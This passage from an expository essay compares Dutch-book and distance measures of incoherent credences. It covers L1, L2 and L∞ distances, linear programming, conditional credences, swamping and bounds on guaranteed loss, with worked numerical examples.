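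We can check this with the agent whose credences are 0.6 and 0.6. With equal stakes of s, the agent loses 0.2s, and unequal stakes don't help the bettor under any of the limits. The nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5), so each credence is off by 0.1.

| Limit on the stakes | Best stake on each bet | Guaranteed loss | Distance to coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute stakes add up to at most 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | L∞: 0.1 |
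| Each absolute stake is at most 1 | 1 | 0.2 | L1: 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Euclidean length is at most 1 | 0.707 | 0.141 | L2: √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.141 |

The neutral/sum rate of Schervish and colleagues is thus the L∞ distance, and neutral/max is the L1 distance. Under L1, (0.5, 0.5) is one of many nearest coherent points. For example, (0.6, 0.4) is also 0.2 away, because L1 distance depends only on the total change to the two credences.

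The equality also explains why the neutral/sum rate for prices of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 on a partition stays at 0.25 if the lowest price is changed to any value from 0 to 0.25. To become coherent, the agent must lower the two large prices by 0.25 each, to 0.55 and 0.45, which leaves nothing for the third proposition. Any third price up to 0.25 can drop to 0 without a larger correction than the other two.

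The stakes must be free to take any value within the limit. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues for one Dutch book measure and a corresponding distance in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015), but she had earlier proposed restricting every stake to −1, 0 or 1. De Bona and Finger show that some incoherent agents escape every Dutch book under that restriction. In their example, the agent has credences of 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B, 0.3 in "A and B" and 0.2 in "exactly one", and the bettor needs twice as large a stake on "A and B" as on the other propositions. If fractions are allowed, the bettor can sell the agent a one-unit bet on "A and B" and a half-unit bet on "exactly one", and buy half-unit bets on A and on B. The payoffs cancel in every world. The agent pays 0.4 and receives 0.3, so it loses 0.1, which is exactly the L1 distance.

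The bettor must also see all the credences before choosing any stake. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, considers a predictor that answers separate questions about A and not-A. On half the inputs it gives A 0 and not-A 0.5, and on the other half it gives A 1 and not-A 0.5. The L1 distance is 0.5 every time. A bettor who sees both answers buys both bets when they total 0.5, sells both when they total 1.5, and makes 0.5 on each input. But if the stake on each bet can depend only on that bet's own price, the bettor can't tell when to buy the bet on not-A and when to sell it, because its price is always 0.5. Kato's theorem implies that this bettor cannot guarantee any profit, even on average. For all the bettor knows, A is true exactly when the predictor gives it 1, in which case each price, taken by itself, matches the frequency of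 its event.

### The linear program

For L∞ and L1, a computer can find the distance by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Number the worlds from 1 to m, and let wᵢⱼ be the truth value of proposition i in world j. The program for L∞ looks for weights π₁, …, πₘ on the worlds and a number ε:

minimize ε, subject to

- −ε ≤ cᵢ − (π₁wᵢ₁ + … + πₘwᵢₘ) ≤ ε for every proposition i,
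- π₁ + … + πₘ = 1, and πⱼ ≥ 0 for every world j.

The sum in the first constraint is the probability that the weights give to proposition i, so ε is the largest error. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value, and here the dual is the bettor's problem:

maximize ℓ, subject to

- S₁(c₁ − w₁ⱼ) + … + Sₙ(cₙ − wₙⱼ) ≥ ℓ for every world j,
- |S₁| + … + |Sₙ| ≤ 1.

The program represents each stake as a nonnegative amount sold to the agent minus a nonnegative amount bought from the agent, which keeps the last constraint linear.

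The solution specifies which bets the bettor should make. If Sᵢ is positive, the agent's credence in proposition i is too high relative to the others, and the bettor should sell the agent a bet on i. If Sᵢ is negative, the credence is too low, and the bettor should buy the bet from the agent. The absolute value of Sᵢ is the share of the total stake to put on that bet, so the bettor makes no bet on i if Sᵢ is zero. The bettor's guaranteed profit is ℓ. A proposition gets a nonzero stake only if its credence differs by the full ε from its value at every nearest coherent point.

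Andrews and Sarkar work through an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's daily return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to a return from −1 to 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to only 0.7833. In the program's solution, the bettor buys a third of a unit on each narrow range, sells a third of a unit on the wide range, and places no bets on the other events in the query. The payoffs cancel, and the bettor keeps a third of the difference, about 0.0111. The corresponding repair raises both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowers the wide one by the same amount.

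In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the bettor's program to test and train language models, and notes that the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with the number of worlds and propositions. The number of worlds can itself be a problem, though, since twenty logically independent propositions produce more than a million. Column generation considers worlds only as the calculation needs them. According to De Bona and Finger, this technique has made it possible to check thousands of probabilities at once.

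De Bona and Finger proved the L∞ and L1 cases in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (2015), using the duality between these programs. They credit Robert Nau with similar results in a 1981 technical report. The distance programs come from the computer scientist Nico Potyka, who they think did not know of the connection with betting. Linear programming doesn't cover L2, because the limit on the stakes is curved, but the minimax proof does.

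### Conditional credences

De Bona and Finger's result also covers conditional credences, such as a credence of 0.5 that the train will be late given that it rains. The corresponding bet takes effect only if it rains. Otherwise the two parties cancel it and nobody pays anything. A probability function P agrees with a credence of q in A given B when

P(A and B) = q × P(B).

The obvious way to measure an error in q is to ask how much q would have to change. But if q becomes q + ε, the equation contains the product of ε and P(B), both of which are unknown. The problem is no longer linear, and an algorithm may settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Potyka's minimal-violation measures avoid this by leaving q alone and measuring how far the equation itself fails:

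P(A and B) − q × P(B) = ε.

They then take the smallest norm of these violations over all probability functions. The L∞ and L1 versions are linear programs, and De Bona and Finger prove that they equal the largest guaranteed loss under the corresponding limits on the stakes.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 that it will rain, 0.09 that it will rain and the train will be late, and 0.5 that the train will be late given rain. To cohere with the first two credences, the third should be 0.9. The bettor sells the agent a bet on "rain and late" with a stake of 0.4, and buys from the agent a conditional bet on "late given rain" with a stake of 0.4 and a bet on rain with a stake of 0.2. The absolute stakes add up to 1.

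If it stays dry, the agent has paid 0.036 for the first bet and received 0.02 for the bet on rain, so it loses 0.016. If it rains, the agent also keeps the 0.2 it received for the conditional bet but owes 0.2 on the rain bet, so it still loses 0.016. Whether the train is late makes no difference, because the two bets on lateness cancel. Potyka's L∞ measure is also 0.016. The L∞ distance found by changing the credences directly is larger, at about 0.025.

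The direct distance is larger because it counts an error in a conditional credence in full, however unlikely the condition. A bettor can profit from the error only when the condition is true, so Potyka's measures multiply the error by the condition's probability, P(B). For unconditional credences the condition is always true, so P(B) is 1 and the two kinds of distance agree. Other researchers had objected that distances between conditional probabilities have only a geometrical meaning. De Bona and Finger reply that this may be true of the direct distances but not of Potyka's.

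### Measures outside the equality

Rates based on escrows do not match a distance under any single norm, but De Bona and Finger show that limiting the sum of the agent's escrows to 1 gives a weighted L∞ distance. This distance divides each error by the agent's escrow per unit of stake, which is c if the credence c is too high and the agent buys, and 1 − c if it is too low and the agent sells. For the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the distance is 0.1/0.6, or 0.167. With the bettor's escrow, the divisors swap and the distance is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Schervish and colleagues' formulas give the same rates.

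Two agents with equal errors can have different rates because the weights depend on the credences. The weights can also make the rate based on the bettor's escrow infinite. If an agent is certain of both A and not-A, the divisor for lowering either credence is zero.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) reports a related formula for Dutch books that unfold over time. The bettor exploits a gap between a predictor's current probabilities and the average of the probabilities it expects to have after updating. Let D be the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the predictor's liability is limited instead of the stakes, the largest share of the predictor's wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D). With D = 0.2, this is about 0.167. The sure loss rises with the distance but is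 smaller than the distance unless both are zero.

Squared error and the KL divergence differ from the norms in a more basic way. If the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 moves to 0.55 and 0.55, halfway to the nearest coherent point, its distance halves under all three norms, and so does its guaranteed loss under each limit. But the squared L2 distance falls to a quarter, from 0.02 to 0.005, and the KL divergence to about a quarter, from 0.041 to 0.010.

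The squared distance has a betting interpretation only if the stakes vary with the agent's errors. The nearest-point proof of de Finetti's theorem uses the errors as stakes, so the agent at 0.6 and 0.6 loses 0.02, which is its squared distance. As the agent approaches coherence, the bettor's margin and stakes shrink together. Squaring the L2 distance does not change how it ranks agents.

The KL divergence can reverse that ranking. It is 0.059 for an agent with credences of 0.62 in A and 0.62 in not-A, and 0.090 for one with credences of 0.95 and 0.25, so the second agent is more incoherent by this measure. But the first agent's credences add up to 1.24 and the second's to only 1.2, and a bettor can take more from the first agent under any of the three limits on stakes.

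## Which measure captures how incoherent a whole set of beliefs is?

Measures can also differ on which of two agents is more incoherent when the agents hold different numbers of beliefs. Suppose one agent has credence 0.6 in each cell of a two-cell partition, and another has credence 0.15 in each cell of a ten-cell partition. The first agent's credences add up to 1.2 and the second's to 1.5, but each set should add up to 1.

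| Measure | Two cells at 0.6 | Ten cells at 0.15 | More incoherent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ distance (neutral/sum) | 0.100 | 0.050 | two cells |
| L1 distance (neutral/max) | 0.200 | 0.500 | ten cells |
| L2 distance | 0.141 | 0.158 | ten cells |
| KL divergence | 0.041 | 0.109 | ten cells |
| Agent's escrow/sum | 0.167 | 0.333 | ten cells |
| Bettor's escrow/sum | 0.250 | 0.059 | two cells |

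The ten-cell agent can become coherent by lowering each credence by 0.05, half the correction the two-cell agent needs, so its L∞ distance is smaller. But its L1 distance is larger, because that measure adds up all ten corrections. In betting terms, a bettor with a total stake of 1 can put only 0.1 on each of the ten cells and wins 0.05. If the limit of 1 applies to each bet separately, the bettor can sell all ten bets at a stake of 1 each and wins 0.5.

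The two escrow rates differ because a bet at 0.15 requires a much smaller deposit from the agent than from the bettor. For ten one-unit bets, the agent deposits 1.5 in total and the bettor 8.5, so the same loss of 0.5 is a third of the agent's deposit but a seventeenth of the bettor's.

### Overall incoherence

Staffel wants to measure the overall degree of incoherence of a credence function, which is all of an agent's credences taken together. She considers distance measures, normalized Dutch books, and an older proposal by Zynda that uses no numerical distances.

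Zynda's measure ranks an agent as more coherent if more of its credences fit together. Suppose two agents have credences in ten unrelated propositions and their negations. The first has a credence of 0.5005 in all twenty, so each pair adds up to 1.001. The second has nine coherent pairs and a credence of 0.99 in both members of the tenth. Any set of these propositions on which the first agent's credences are coherent is also one on which the second agent's are, but only the second agent has any coherent pairs, so Zynda's measure ranks the second as more coherent. L1 distance gives the opposite ranking, with 0.01 for the first agent and 0.98 for the second.

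Zynda had already accepted this consequence in a footnote. He grants that someone whose credences are all numerically close to a probability function would do very badly on his measure, and he suggests that closeness and coherence of parts are two different notions, both worth developing. Staffel replies that only closeness matches what people ordinarily mean by a degree of incoherence. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of her later book *Unsettled Thoughts*, finds her case for quantitative measures convincing. Zynda's measure identifies which of an agent's credences can be used together without repair, but it is a poor guide to approximation, because an agent can bring all its credences much closer to coherence without improving its ranking.

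### The swamping problem

Staffel's main objection to neutral/sum is that it ignores everything except the worst Dutch book. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A, and coherent credences of 0.5 in both B and not-B, where A and B are unrelated. The agent's neutral/sum rate is 0.1. If its credences in B and not-B were also 0.6, it would seem more incoherent, since it would have made the same mistake twice, but its rate would still be 0.1.

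When the bettor combines two Dutch books, the losses add up, and so do the stakes. Each book here has a rate of loss (loss divided by stakes) of 0.2/2, so together they have a rate of 0.4/4, which is the same. In general, adding the numerators and the denominators of two fractions gives a fraction between them, or equal to both if they are the same. Adding a second book can therefore never raise the rate above the higher of the two.

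If the second book has a lower ratio, the bettor leaves it out. Staffel's example is an agent with credences of 0.6 in a proposition, 0.5 in its negation and 0.9 in a logical truth. The first two credences allow a rate of 0.05 and the third a rate of 0.1. The bettor gets the best rate by betting only on the logical truth, so the other mistake doesn't affect the result, an effect Staffel calls swamping.

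Swamping can also make an agent seem to improve when its credences have become less coherent, so Staffel considers neutral/sum unsuitable for judging reasoning. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A, and 0.5 in both members of ten other such pairs. After thinking it over, the agent has a credence of 0.59 in both members of all eleven pairs. The neutral/sum rate falls from 0.1 to 0.09, even though the agent has made one mistake slightly smaller and added ten new ones. The L1 distance rises from 0.2 to 1.98.

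The measure that Staffel favours limits each stake separately. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, describe it as the largest guaranteed loss when no bet has a stake of more than 1. This is the neutral/max measure, and its matching distance is L1. Because the total stake is not limited, the bettor has no reason to leave out a profitable Dutch book. The agent with credences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 now loses 0.1 on the first pair and 0.1 on the logical truth, for a total of 0.2.

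De Bona and Finger prove that L1 is the only distance in its family of norms, which includes L2 and L∞, that always adds up separate conflicts in this way. In their example, an agent has credence 0.5 in A, 0.6 in not-A, 0.7 in B, and 0.8 in "B and C". The first two credences add up to more than 1, and the agent is more confident in "B and C" than in B alone. The L1 distance is 0.1 for each conflict and 0.2 for the whole set, while the L∞ distance is 0.05 both for each conflict and for the whole set.

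This is a strong argument against L∞ as a measure of overall incoherence, but a weaker one for L1. Hess and Levine study measures that sum a penalty for each credence, and all of these add up conflicts about unrelated matters. Squared L2 distance and the KL divergence are of this kind, so neither suffers from swamping. They differ from L1 in how many small errors they treat as equal to one large one. Staffel's choice of L1 therefore rests partly on the betting interpretation, in which each extra hundredth of error costs the agent the same amount.

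### When new beliefs make things worse

Suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A forms a thousand coherent credences about unrelated coin tosses. Its L1 and L∞ distances don't change, because the smallest repair leaves the new credences alone. De Bona and Finger prove that adding a credence can never reduce any of these distances, since any repair of the longer list also repairs the shorter one.

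If we instead average the incoherence by dividing the L1 distance by the number of credences, we get 0.1 for the original agent but only about 0.0002 after the thousand additions. The agent could look almost coherent by adding credences about coins, without correcting any of its original ones.

Adding a credence can increase incoherence, even if the new credence seems to take no part in any conflict. De Bona and Finger consider an agent with credences of 0.6 in "A and B" and 0.5 in "A but not B". The two propositions can't both be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The credences add up to 1.1, so the L1 distance is 0.1. Now the agent adds a credence of 0.8 in A, which is coherent with either of the other two taken alone. But the probabilities of the first two propositions must add up to the probability of A, and here they add up to 1.1 instead of 0.8, so the L1 distance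 rises to 0.3.

### Three postulates that conflict

De Bona and Finger use the same example to show that no measure can have three properties that the computer scientist Matthias Thimm had proposed:

- Consistency: the measure is zero if the credences are coherent and positive if they are not.
- Continuity: small changes in the credences make only small changes in the measure.
- Independence: removing a credence that belongs to no minimal conflict leaves the measure unchanged.

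A minimal conflict is an incoherent set of credences that becomes coherent if you remove any one of them. Independence comes from work on classical logic, where researchers treat minimal conflicts as the causes of inconsistency. On this view, a belief outside all minimal conflicts should make no difference to how inconsistent the whole set is.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 + ε in "A and B", where ε is a small positive number, 0.5 in "A but not B", and 0.8 in A. The first two credences add up to more than 1, so together they form a minimal conflict. It is the only one, because the credence in A is coherent with either of them alone. By independence, removing the credence in A must leave the measure unchanged, so the three credences must be exactly as incoherent as the first two.

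As ε shrinks to zero, the first two credences approach 0.5 and 0.5, which are coherent, so consistency and continuity require their incoherence to shrink to zero. The incoherence of all three must then shrink to zero too. But when ε is zero, the three credences are still incoherent, because the first two imply that A has probability 1 and the agent gives it 0.8. Consistency requires a positive value at ε = 0, so the measure has to jump, which continuity forbids. The L1 distance avoids the jump by violating independence. It equals ε for the first two credences and 0.2 + ε for all three.

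The postulates clash because there are two ways to repair a set of beliefs. One, used in classical logic, is to drop beliefs, and dropping either of the first two credences removes every conflict. The other, which a distance measures, is to keep the beliefs and adjust the credences. Adjusting the first two just enough to make them coherent with each other leaves them in conflict with the third.

De Bona and Finger weaken independence because they think consistency is indispensable and continuity reflects the fact that credences are quantities. In their version, a repair widens credences into ranges until some probability function fits all of them. A credence is "innocuous" if it is compatible with every repair. Their weaker condition requires only that removing an innocuous credence leave the measure unchanged.

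One repair of the original credences widens 0.6 to [0.55, 0.6], 0.5 to [0.45, 0.5], and 0.8 to [0.8, 1]. A probability function can fit the first two ranges only at their lower ends, and it must then give A probability 1. A credence of exactly 0.8 in A doesn't fit this repair, so it isn't innocuous, and a measure may take account of it. Credences about unrelated coin tosses, however, fit every repair.

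Thimm and others had already suggested a weaker condition that applies only to beliefs that share no basic propositions with the rest. De Bona and Finger object that such beliefs are probably rare in practice. Their own condition covers more cases and is still compatible with consistency and continuity. L1, L2 and L∞ all satisfy it. They expect identifying innocuous credences to be computationally very hard, but calculating a distance doesn't require it.

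So the theorem counts against looking only at which sets of credences are coherent, as Zynda's measure does, but it gives no reason to abandon distances. Zynda's approach also has trouble with continuity, since credences of 0.50001 in a proposition and 0.5 in its negation are incoherent, but lowering the first by 0.00001 makes them coherent.

### Counting the same mistake twice

Staffel's measure depends on how the agent's beliefs are listed. Suppose the list contains two wordings of A and two of not-A, and the agent has credence 0.6 in each of the four. The L1 distance is 0.4, twice its value with one wording of each, though the agent has no new opinion about the world. The bettor can bet on both wordings, so a limit of 1 per bet allows a total of 2 on A. The L∞ distance stays at 0.1. With two wordings of A but only one of not-A, the L1 distance stays at 0.2, because lowering the single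 credence in not-A to 0.4 makes the whole set coherent.

One solution is to list propositions instead of sentences, so that logically equivalent wordings count only once. But people can give different credences to equivalent claims when they don't notice the equivalence, and De Bona and Staffel use sentences to represent such agents. Listing propositions also still counts near-duplicates separately. "It will rain" and "it will rain and the sun will rise" aren't logically equivalent, but someone who makes a mistake about one will usually repeat it in the other.

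Weights are more flexible. De Bona and Finger show that if each bet has its own limit, the matching L1 distance multiplies each error by the limit for that bet. With a limit of 0.5 for each of the four sentences, the distance is 0.2 again. But somebody has to decide which beliefs are duplicates and how much weight to give them, and neither the credences nor the theorem determines that.

Counting repetitions is sometimes right. Hess and Levine let the same event appear several times in a list because several experts may have estimated it. If each estimate is a frequency from separate observations, Hess and Levine weight it by the number of observations, so two estimates from separate samples count for more than one. But a person who repeats the same opinion in other words adds no new observations.

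### Agents with different numbers of beliefs

An agent with more beliefs has more opportunities to be incoherent. Suppose one agent has credences about a thousand unrelated propositions and their negations, and each pair adds up to 1.001. Another has only two credences, 0.95 in a proposition and 0.95 in its negation. The L1 distances are 1 and 0.9, so the first agent is more incoherent in total, and a bettor who can stake 1 on every proposition will win more from it. But it would be odd to conclude that the first agent reasons less carefully, because its L∞ distance is 0.0005 and the second agent's is 0.45. Their average distances per credence are also 0.0005 and 0.45.

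A measure that always stays between 0 and 1 cannot also add up separate conflicts, because enough copies of even a tiny conflict would total more than 1. De Bona and Finger report that, in this family of norms, only L∞ always stays within these limits. They note that Staffel's measure could be rescaled to do so, but it would then no longer add up separate conflicts.

An agent with no opinions has a distance of zero, and removing a credence never increases the distance, so an incoherent agent can lower its score by giving up opinions. A low total is therefore a doubtful sign of good reasoning unless the agents being compared have opinions about the same things. The fairest comparison uses one fixed list of propositions on which both agents have credences. If their opinions don't overlap, the total depends on how many opinions each agent has as well as how badly they fit together, and an average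 can be lowered by adding credences that contribute little incoherence.

### One correct measure or several?

Philosophers and computer scientists want measures of incoherence for different purposes. These purposes place different demands on a measure, as the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argues in a paper whose abstract appears in Improbable Research's *Measuring a person's incoherence* (2015). Someone deciding whether any part of a database needs a large correction should use L∞, whose swamping is not a defect for this purpose. Someone measuring how much correction the whole database needs should use L1. A trader comparing returns on a deposit needs an escrow rate. Konek goes further and denies that any measure of exposure to Dutch books shows how well credences guide action.

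No single measure is therefore likely to be correct for every purpose, although consistency and continuity are reasonable requirements for any measure. Staffel's choice is good for measuring overall incoherence on a fixed list without duplicates, because it counts every mistake and has a clear meaning in terms of bets. It is less suitable for ranking agents with very different numbers of beliefs. Even on a fixed list, someone who thinks that one large error is worse than many small ones with the same total has a reason to prefer squared distance, and the idea of overall incoherence does not show that this view is wrong.

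## Does slight incoherence guarantee that losses stay slight?

Zynda's defence of coherence as an ideal depends on there being some benefit to coming closer to it. The obvious candidate is protection from sure losses, which full coherence rules out and near coherence might keep small. A small L∞ distance does keep the guaranteed loss small in proportion to the total stakes. But an agent with a tiny L∞ distance can still lose half of what it spends, or nearly all of it if it bets often enough.

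### The bound

Suppose that each of the agent's credences lies within ε of the corresponding value in some coherent assignment p. Let the bettor choose any stakes. Each price differs from the truth value by cᵢ − wᵢ, which is the sum of an error, cᵢ − pᵢ, and a remainder, pᵢ − wᵢ. The agent's loss in world w is therefore

[S₁(c₁ − p₁) + … + Sₙ(cₙ − pₙ)] + [S₁(p₁ − w₁) + … + Sₙ(pₙ − wₙ)].

The first bracket is the same in every world. None of its terms can exceed ε times the absolute stake, so the bracket is at most ε(|S₁| + … + |Sₙ|). The second bracket is what the agent would lose by making the same bets at the coherent prices p, and by de Finetti's theorem it cannot be positive in every world. So in at least one world the agent loses no more than the first bracket, and

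guaranteed loss ≤ ε × (|S₁| + … + |Sₙ|).

For example, an agent with credences of 0.51 in both A and not-A is within 0.01 of coherence. No bettor can be sure of taking more than one cent from it per dollar of total stakes.

No smaller bound would hold, because when ε is the L∞ distance itself, the minimax argument shows that some choice of stakes forces a loss of exactly ε per unit. The same equality gives the converse, that if no bettor can force a loss above ε per unit, some coherent assignment lies within ε of each of the agent's credences. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026), a paper on language models, gives a short proof of both directions and credits the result to earlier work.

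All the credences must be compared with the same coherent assignment. Suppose an agent is certain that a river will rise by more than 100 centimetres, has credence 0.99 that it will rise by more than 99, 0.98 for more than 98, and so on down to 0 for more than 0. Each claim entails the next, so the credences should never fall as we go down the list. Any two neighbours are within 0.005 of coherence, and a bettor who can bet only on neighbours gets a small return relative to the stakes. But a bettor who can use the whole list sells the agent a bet on the first claim for 1 and buys a bet on the last for nothing. The agent loses at least 1 on total stakes of 2, a rate of 0.5.

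Dragonevskiy proves a limit on this kind of accumulation. If each step in a chain of inferences lowers the credence by at most δ more than its premises justify, then n steps lower it by at most nδ more than is justified. The river example reaches this limit, with a hundred steps that each lower the credence by 0.01 too much.

### Stakes without a limit

The bound is a rate, so it doesn't limit the total loss. An agent within 0.0001 of coherence can still lose 1,000 for certain if the stakes add up to ten million. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models give, treats the result as a yes or no.

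In practice, the agent's wealth limits the stakes. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation, with 1 unit of money and no credit. Buying a bet on each at stake s costs 1.2s, so s can be at most 0.833, and the agent can lose at most 0.167. This maximum loss equals its rate under agent's escrow/sum, because its whole wealth serves as its deposit.

The limit of D/(1 + D) that *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* gives for books that span a change of opinion has the same source. Suppose an agent prices a bet at 0.7 today but expects its price to average 0.5 after it has learned something. With a stake of s, the bettor makes three trades:

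- The bettor sells the agent the bet today for 0.7s.
- The bettor also buys from the agent, for 0.5s, a contract that will pay whatever the bet's later price turns out to be.
- When the later price is known, the bettor uses the payment from that contract to buy the bet back.

The agent is 0.2s poorer, whatever it has learned. But it could owe as much as s on the contract, so its remaining wealth, 1 − 0.2s, must be at least s. This again limits the stake to 0.833 and the loss to 0.167 of the agent's wealth. Even an agent whose two prices are 1 and 0 can lose at most half its wealth this way.

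### Many small errors

A raffle has 1,000 tickets and one prize of 1. An agent that considers the tickets equally likely to win should have credence 0.001 that any given ticket will win, but its credence is 0.002. Each credence is off by only 0.001, yet if a bettor sells the agent every ticket at 0.002 each, the agent pays 2 and gets back 1.

| Normalization | Total size of the bets | Guaranteed loss | Rate |
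|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral/sum | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Bettor's escrow/sum | 998 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Agent's escrow/sum | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neutral/max | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bound holds, since 0.001 times 1,000 is 1, but it is not very reassuring because the total stakes are 500 times what the agent spends. Each ticket counts as a stake of 1 because it could pay 1, though only one ticket can win.

In a large enough raffle, an agent can lose nearly all the money it spends, however small a positive limit we set on its L∞ distance from coherence. If there are n tickets and the agent buys them all at k/n each, it pays k for a prize of 1 and loses (k − 1)/k of its money, but its L∞ distance is only (k − 1)/n. With a million tickets and k = 10, the distance is 0.000009 and the agent loses 90 per cent of what it spends.

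A credence of 0.002 is only 0.001 higher than a credence of 0.001, but it is twice as large, and this ratio matters for guaranteed losses. If an agent only buys bets, and each credence c is at most (1 + δ) times the value p that some coherent assignment gives the same proposition, then the agent's expected return according to that assignment is at least T/(1 + δ), where T is the total it spends. It must get back at least that much in some world, so its guaranteed loss is at most δ/(1 + δ) of what it spends. For the raffle, δ is 1 and the limit is one half, which is exactly what the agent loses. If none of its credences exceeded the coherent value by more than 1 per cent of that value, it could not be sure to lose more than about 1 per cent of what it spent, however many tickets there were. Selling a bet on a proposition amounts to buying one on its negation, so for sales the condition is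 that 1 − c is at most (1 + δ) times 1 − p.

However, the bettor needs more than 500 bets to make a Dutch book. Any 500 tickets cost the agent exactly 1 in total, and their prices are coherent with one another because they match a possible assignment of probabilities in which one of the 500 is certain to win. With 501 tickets, the guaranteed loss is only 0.002. An agent that faces only small books is therefore much safer than one would expect from its neutral/max rate of 1.

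### Repeated books

An agent can also repeat the same small mistake. Suppose that for every toss of a coin it has credence 0.501 in heads and 0.501 in tails, so its L∞ distance is 0.001. If it spends all its money on equal bets on both, it pays 1.002 for every 1 it gets back and loses just under 0.2 per cent of its money. The bettor then offers the same bets on the next toss.

An agent that loses 0.2 per cent of its current wealth in each round has about 82 per cent of its original wealth after 100 rounds, half after roughly 346, and about 13.5 per cent after 1,000. It never quite runs out of money, because the bets shrink as it gets poorer. If it lost 0.2 per cent of its original wealth in each round, it would have nothing left after 500 rounds.

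If an agent loses a small fraction r of its wealth in each round, the fraction left after n rounds is about e^(−rn), so doubling the number of rounds reduces its wealth about as much as doubling r. To keep 99 per cent of its wealth through 1,000 rounds, an agent can lose only about 0.001 per cent in each. The tolerable amount of incoherence therefore depends on how often the agent bets, which cannot be determined by measuring its credences at a single time.

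Repetition does give the agent a chance to notice that it is losing. It considers every bet fair, yet after ten rounds it has lost about 2 per cent without winning one. If it made only these bets, it would have good reason to stop, but if its other bets rose and fell by 5 per cent a day, it might take much longer to notice the steady loss.

### A margin that prevents Dutch books

An agent that knows its L∞ distance ε to coherence can protect itself without changing its credences. To do so, it buys a bet only if the price is at least ε below its credence, and sells one only if the price is at least ε above it.

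Some coherent assignment p lies within ε of each of the agent's credences. The agent therefore pays no more than the price given by p when it buys, and receives no less when it sells. Under p, each of its bets has an expected gain of at least zero, and so does any set of them. A set of bets that lost money in every world would have a negative expected gain under p, so no bettor can make a Dutch book against the agent.

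With credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, the margin is 0.1, so the agent buys each bet at 0.5 or less and sells it at 0.7 or more. If it buys both bets, it pays at most 1 and gets back 1. If it sells both, it receives at least 1.4 and pays out 1. With a margin of 0.09, it would buy both for 1.02 and lose 0.02.

If the agent uses the same margin for every proposition, ε is always the smallest margin that prevents a sure loss. At the original prices, the bettor can find stakes that add up to 1 and force a loss of ε. A margin of m saves the agent m on these bets, so if m is less than ε, the agent still loses ε − m. The neutral/sum rate is therefore the discount per unit of stake that the agent must demand to be safe, a practical meaning that Schervish and colleagues had not found for it. For the raffle, the discount is only 0.001 a ticket, but it halves the price the agent will pay.

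The margin is a special case of Peter Walley's 1991 theory of lower and upper previsions, in which an agent has separate buying and selling prices for each bet. As *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) explains, the agent may remain undecided about the prices in between. Walley showed, and Dragonevskiy restates, that such prices avoid sure loss exactly when some coherent assignment gives every proposition a value within its range. Widening each credence by ε on both sides makes the ranges just wide enough to contain a coherent assignment.

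For single prices, avoiding sure loss is equivalent to coherence, according to *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018), but for price ranges Walley has a stricter condition that he also calls coherence. The agent with ranges of 0.5 to 0.7 for both A and not-A is safe from Dutch books but fails this condition because its prices conflict. It will buy a bet on not-A for 0.5, which has the same payoffs as selling a bet on A for 0.5, yet it refuses to sell a bet on A for less than 0.7.

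The margin can also make the agent refuse a sure gain. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out that an agent can avoid sure loss even if its buying price is below the least that the bet could pay. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a logical truth and uses a margin of 0.1. It will pay at most 0.8 for a bet that is certain to pay 1, so it refuses to buy the bet at 0.85. A margin of 1 would protect any agent, but only by preventing almost all bets.

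### Transaction costs

Ordinary transaction costs can also discourage Dutch books. One objection in the discussion of the LessWrong post *dutch books and decision theory an introduction* is that no rational person would make the bets, because they have an expected gain of zero and presumably cost something to arrange. The bettor can respond by offering a better price. If the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 can buy each bet for 0.55, it expects to gain 0.05 on each, but it pays 1.1 for both and loses 0.1.

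However, the bettor can afford to give away only ε per unit of stake, because the book can win no more than that. Suppose that every bet costs 1 per cent of its stake to arrange. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is still worth exploiting, since the bettor can win 10 per cent of the total stakes. But if the credences are 0.501 and 0.501, the bettor can win only 0.1 per cent, which is less than the bets cost to arrange. So the objection is a weak general reply to Dutch book arguments, but it is a good reason to worry less about very slight incoherence.

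Unlike the margin, a fee goes to a third party. Suppose the first agent must pay a fee of 0.1 on each bet and therefore offers the bettor only 0.5 per bet. The bettor receives 1 and pays out 1, so has no reason to make the bets. But if the bets go ahead anyway, the agent spends 1.2 including fees, gets back 1 and is still 0.2 poorer.

Financial mathematics has a close parallel to Walley's condition. In many markets an investor buys at a higher "ask" price and sells at a lower "bid" price. *Arbitrage in markets with bid-ask spreads* (2014) proves that such a market has no arbitrage exactly when a suitable probability measure fits the quoted prices. *Discrete asset pricing under transaction costs and model uncertainty* (2026) treats proportional transaction costs as a kind of bid-ask spread and replaces the usual single price with a "shadow price" within the spread. Nobody has to trade at the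 shadow price, just as nobody has to trade at p in the margin argument.

### Guaranteed, expected and actual loss

The actual loss from a Dutch book may be much greater than the guaranteed loss. The agent with incoherent weather forecasts was certain to lose at least 0.2, but it would lose 1.2 if the day turned out cold and dry. A bound on the guaranteed loss therefore limits only the smallest amount the agent could lose.

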